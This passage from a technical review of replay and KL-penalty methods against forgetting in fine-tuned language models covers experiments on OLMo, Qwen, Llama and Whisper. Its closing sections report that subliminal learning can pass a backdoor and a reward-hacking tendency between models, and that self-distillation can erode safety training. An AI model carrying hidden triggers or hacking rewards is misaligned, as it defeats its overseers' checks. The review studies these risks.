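Marek and colleagues also tried ordinary training on the replay text, with each token as the label. This caused more forgetting than using no replay when the text was the OLMo 3 documents. On the model's own text, it worked less well than the KL penalty, even though the two methods have the same gradient on average.

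Both results follow from the gradient on each token's score, which for an ordinary label is $P_i - y_i$. With the KL penalty, the base model's probability replaces $y_i$. Suppose the base model gives a full stop a probability of 0.9 at some position, and fine-tuning hasn't yet changed the model.

| Replay text and loss | Gradient on the full stop's score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Any text, KL penalty | 0 every time | 0 |
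| Model's own text, ordinary labels | −0.1 nine times in ten, +0.9 once in ten | 0 |
| Another model's text, with a full stop 60% of the time, ordinary labels | −0.1 six times in ten, +0.9 four times in ten | +0.3 |

In the second row, the gradients cancel over many samples but not within a small batch, so the model drifts randomly. In the third, they don't cancel at all, and the model learns to punctuate like the other model. The KL penalty avoids this because it trains the model to match the base model's probabilities, even on text the other model wrote.

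### Limits of sampled replay

A penalty can't create room for new information in a model that is already full. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly English. When they then taught it Spanish with the KL penalty, every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. A model that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that had started out equally good.

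With enough capacity, replay lets a trainer use a high learning rate, and so finish sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate usually causes. Joshi and colleagues found that training more gently could also prevent much forgetting, but it takes longer.

The Verilog experiment is the paper's only one on a billion-parameter model, and its tests are all multiple-choice. In earlier experiments, such scores changed little even when a model's style changed a lot, so they can't show whether Llama still answered requests for advice in its usual tone and at its usual length. It may not have, because the replay text consisted of documents rather than conversations. A penalty on an essay about Cinderella preserves the way the model writes essays, but it preserves the way the model chats only to the extent that both depend on the same parameters.

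### Replay from short descriptions of tasks

If a trainer knows some of the abilities worth keeping, the base model can write practice questions for them. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) calls a list of such abilities a Task Bank. Each entry has a name, a short description of the task and its format, and sometimes a few examples. The frozen base model writes questions and answers for each entry. The trainer mixes these with the new data and uses ordinary labels on the whole mixture.

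Their main bank had four entries, covering general knowledge, school maths, everyday situations and yes-or-no questions about a passage. They trained Qwen3-4B on C-STANCE, where the model judges a text's attitude to a topic, and tested it on four tasks outside the bank.

| Test outside the bank | Before | New data only | Replay of one task | Replay of four, stored examples | Replay of four, self-generated |
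|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 87.7% | 81.6% | 81.0% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 60.9% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| Everyday physics | 83.6% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 32.0% | 30.3% | 30.3% | 34.5% | 35.1% |
| Average change | – | −4.34 | −3.99 | +0.86 | +1.07 |

All four methods raised the score on C-STANCE by nearly 28 points, so the protection didn't reduce the gain there. Self-generated questions did as well as stored ones, and replaying four tasks protected far more than replaying one. But tasks outside the bank can still be related to it. The arithmetic problems, which account for most of the average gain, resemble the bank's school maths, and the science questions resemble its general knowledge.

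A model can also lose correct answers without its average accuracy falling. In two runs without replay, an average of 3.56% of all answers on the outside tests went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed. Cho and colleagues therefore measured retention, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct. After training on medical questions with all four entries, retention on the outside tests was 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which was 3 to 4 points higher than with the better half of the bank. When the 4-billion-parameter model was told about the new task and chose two entries itself, retention was 95.7%, compared with 92.9% for a random choice, but the smaller models chose no better than chance.

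Replay can reduce what a model gains from new training data. When replayed examples replaced new ones instead of adding to them, taking up 59 of 256 places, the worst loss on an outside test shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on medical questions fell from 1.17 points to 0.49. Some of the forgetting also came from a high learning rate. Without replay, the 1.7-billion-parameter model retained 97% of its answers and gained 12 points on C-STANCE at a hundredth of the usual rate. At the usual rate, it retained 33% and got worse at C-STANCE.

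In another trial, the model itself proposed extra entries for the bank. Its accuracy on arithmetic word problems then fell from 78% to 20%. Part of the drop came from a change of format, as the scoring program found no valid number in 303 of 512 answers, up from 92. Cho and colleagues point out that their generator for such entries writes only four-option questions. Practice at picking an option may do little to preserve the habit of ending an answer with a number, so a trainer who wants to keep a convention should include it in the replay.

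### Holding the predictions on the question steady

The new training data contain some text that fine-tuning normally leaves out of the loss, namely the questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfAug*, put the penalty there. For a question $x$ and answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = -\log P_\Phi(y \mid x) + \alpha \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\Phi}(\,\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,P_{\Phi_0}(\,\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

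A penalty on the question keeps the model's next-word predictions there close to the base model's, while the model learns the answer from the label. People wrote the questions, but the base model supplies the targets for the penalty, as in the KL penalty on OLMo 3's documents. The penalty requires no extra data, and it doesn't pull directly against the label as a penalty on the answer would.

The test questions each came with several retrieved documents, so there was plenty of input text. The CRAG score in the table is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, as a percentage of all questions. IFEval again measures instruction following, and the base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

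| Training on CRAG | CRAG score | IFEval | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −13.1 | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 48.8% | 73.7% |
| LoRA on rewritten answers (rewriting SDFT) | 4.3 | 54.7% | 73.3% |
| LoRA with self-generated instructions replayed | 6.2 | 58.0% | 73.6% |
| LoRA with SelfAug | 10.9 | 62.1% | 74.0% |

Rewriting the answers recovered only about a quarter of the lost ability to follow instructions. This is good evidence that better targets for the new task can leave other behaviour unprotected. SelfAug recovered more than half and gave the best performance on the new task. General knowledge hardly changed under any method, so fine-tuning again mostly damaged how the model answers.

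SelfAug's advantage was smaller in other experiments. On a second dataset, the IFEval score was 68.0% with SelfAug, 66.7% with rewritten answers and 63.8% with LoRA alone. With Llama-3-8B, SelfAug was one point better than LoRA after training on CRAG. Huang and colleagues also report the best of five runs, which can exaggerate small differences.

### Whisper's other languages

A penalty on predictions failed in an experiment with Whisper. In a Cambridge master's thesis, *Distilling and Forgetting in Large Pre-Trained Models*, Wu (2023) fine-tuned Whisper-tiny on 78 hours of English meetings. The model's word error rate fell from 27.7% to 20.6% on the meetings but rose from 37.2% to 59.9% on French audiobooks.

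Wu wanted to preserve Whisper's performance on French without using any French recordings. Whisper takes a control token that names the language, so Wu ran it on the English recordings with the French token and saved the text it produced. Training then penalised the model for departing from that text. This method, Task Alignment Consolidation, adapts Learning without Forgetting to speech. Wu hoped that Whisper would write French words that sounded like the English ones, and that preserving this odd behaviour would also preserve its performance on French.

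The method didn't work in this set of runs, where the French error rate was higher with the penalty (48.3% to 49.4%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (45.1%). The recorded text was mostly gibberish, with frequent loops. For one sentence, Whisper repeatedly wrote "fois-tu vu une". The base model had produced these targets from inputs on which it behaved nothing like a French recogniser. Larger Whisper models wrote much better French from English speech, so Wu suggests that the method might work for them.

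Elastic weight consolidation did better. This method penalises changes to the parameters instead of changes to the predictions, and it penalises some parameters more than others:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\Phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2, \qquad F_i = \sum_{(x,y)} \left(\frac{\partial \log P_{\Phi_0}(y \mid x)}{\partial \Phi_i}\right)^{2}$$

As before, $\Delta_i$ is the change in parameter $i$, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the base model's predictions depend on it. To compute $F_i$ for French, the trainer runs the base model on French recordings with their transcripts, finds how much a small change in each parameter would alter the log-probability of each transcript, and adds up the squares for each parameter across the transcripts. If one parameter has an $F_i$ of 100 and another has an $F_i$ of 1, changing the first adds a hundred times as much to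 the penalty as changing the second by the same amount, so training mostly changes parameters that have little effect on the model's French predictions. Li and Hoiem had tried a penalty that treated all parameters alike, and it preserved performance on old tasks less well than matching outputs did.

| Training | English meetings | French | Average of seven languages | English talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
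| None | 27.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.6% | 59.9% | 57.9% | 6.5% |
| With $F_i$ from French recordings | 21.8% | 38.1% | 43.3% | 7.3% |
| With $F_i$ from the English meetings | 22.5% | 48.9% | – | 6.3% |

Whisper kept almost all of its accuracy on French and much of its accuracy on the six other languages, although Wu had used only French data. It evidently uses many of the same parameters for all seven languages. Accuracy on English talks was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, so protecting one kind of speech can make fine-tuning change another more.

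The comparison is uneven because the successful version used transcribed French recordings and the penalty on predictions did not. When Wu computed $F_i$ from the English meetings instead, the results matched ordinary fine-tuning stopped early, so in that case the penalty had only slowed training.

The two kinds of penalty are also close relatives. For small changes in the parameters, the KL divergence between the base and tuned models is approximately

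$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $F_{ij}$ extends $F_i$ to pairs of parameters. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the terms with $i = j$. It is therefore roughly a KL penalty on whatever data the trainer used to compute $F_i$, and the thesis is better evidence about the choice of inputs than about predictions and parameters. A fairer test would play Whisper the French recordings, record its own predictions and penalise changes to those. This wouldn't even need the transcripts.

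### Traits that the text does not show

Replay sometimes protects behaviour that doesn't appear in the replay text, and subliminal learning might explain why. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment, reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which a model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer owls too.

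Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. Training the student to match the teacher on any text moves its parameters in a direction that, on balance, leads towards the teacher's. The same reasoning applies to replay, with the base model as teacher and the partly fine-tuned model as student. If $\Delta$ is the whole change in the parameters so far, a small step of size $\eta$ on the KL penalty changes them by $-\eta F\Delta$, and the way back to the base model is $-\Delta$. Multiplying the two gives

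$$(-\eta F \Delta)\cdot(-\Delta) = \eta\,\Delta^{\!\top} F \Delta \;\ge\; 0$$

The right-hand side is about $2\eta$ times the KL divergence on the replay text, by the approximation above. So if the model's predictions on that text have changed at all, the penalty pulls the parameters back towards the base model, which may also restore traits that depend on the same parameters. The penalty doesn't protect traits that depend on other parameters, because changes to those don't affect the predictions on the replay text.

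*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In one experiment, a student wrote ordinary text, which was screened for animal words, and learned to match the probabilities of a teacher that preferred bears. The student acquired the preference. When the researchers left 43 animal names out of the loss, the effect shrank drastically but didn't vanish. Most of it had therefore come from the probability that the teacher gave to words like "bear" at positions where the text had something else. A KL penalty includes this information, which is mostly missing from sampled text, so this is another reason to expect the penalty to preserve more than training on sampled text would.

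Tang and colleagues also found that the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, though it is much weaker without one. Among students trained on a teacher's numbers, 97% of those that began as the same model as the teacher came to prefer the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 points. When the models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, the share was 19% and the typical increase was 0.8 points. Replay always uses the same model, which is the most favourable condition for the effect.

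Even so, subliminal learning is at most part of the explanation for what replay preserves, because the choice of replayed text plainly matters. Matching the old network's outputs on handwritten digits saved less than three of the ten points that Li and Hoiem's classifier lost, and matching Whisper's false French saved nothing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through eight new kinds of data, such as lists of names, but cites a result that the training and test prompts must share some context. By that account, replayed documents could fail to protect a trait that appears only in chats. A simpler explanation for the good results of Marek and Cho and their colleagues is that their replay covered a wide range of subjects.

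One could test the idea directly by giving a base model a harmless preference for owls, fine-tuning it on data that would normally erase the preference, and replaying text that never mentions animals. The replay experiments described here don't include such a test.

The penalty applies equally to all of the base model's behaviour, so it should preserve unwanted traits as easily as wanted ones. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transmit a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in a simulated task, although the effect is sensitive to the exact setup. If a base model has such a fault, replay might preserve it during fine-tuning that would otherwise have weakened it.

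Training on a model's own text doesn't reliably preserve good behaviour either. According to *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models that repeatedly learn from their own output can gradually lose their safety training, even when the material is harmless. The model changes in each round, so the next round starts from a slightly altered teacher. The replay methods above use a frozen base model throughout, which should prevent this kind of drift within a single round of fine-tuning. But if a trainer then uses the tuned model as the base for the next round, the new targets will also lack any behaviour that the first round failed to protect.
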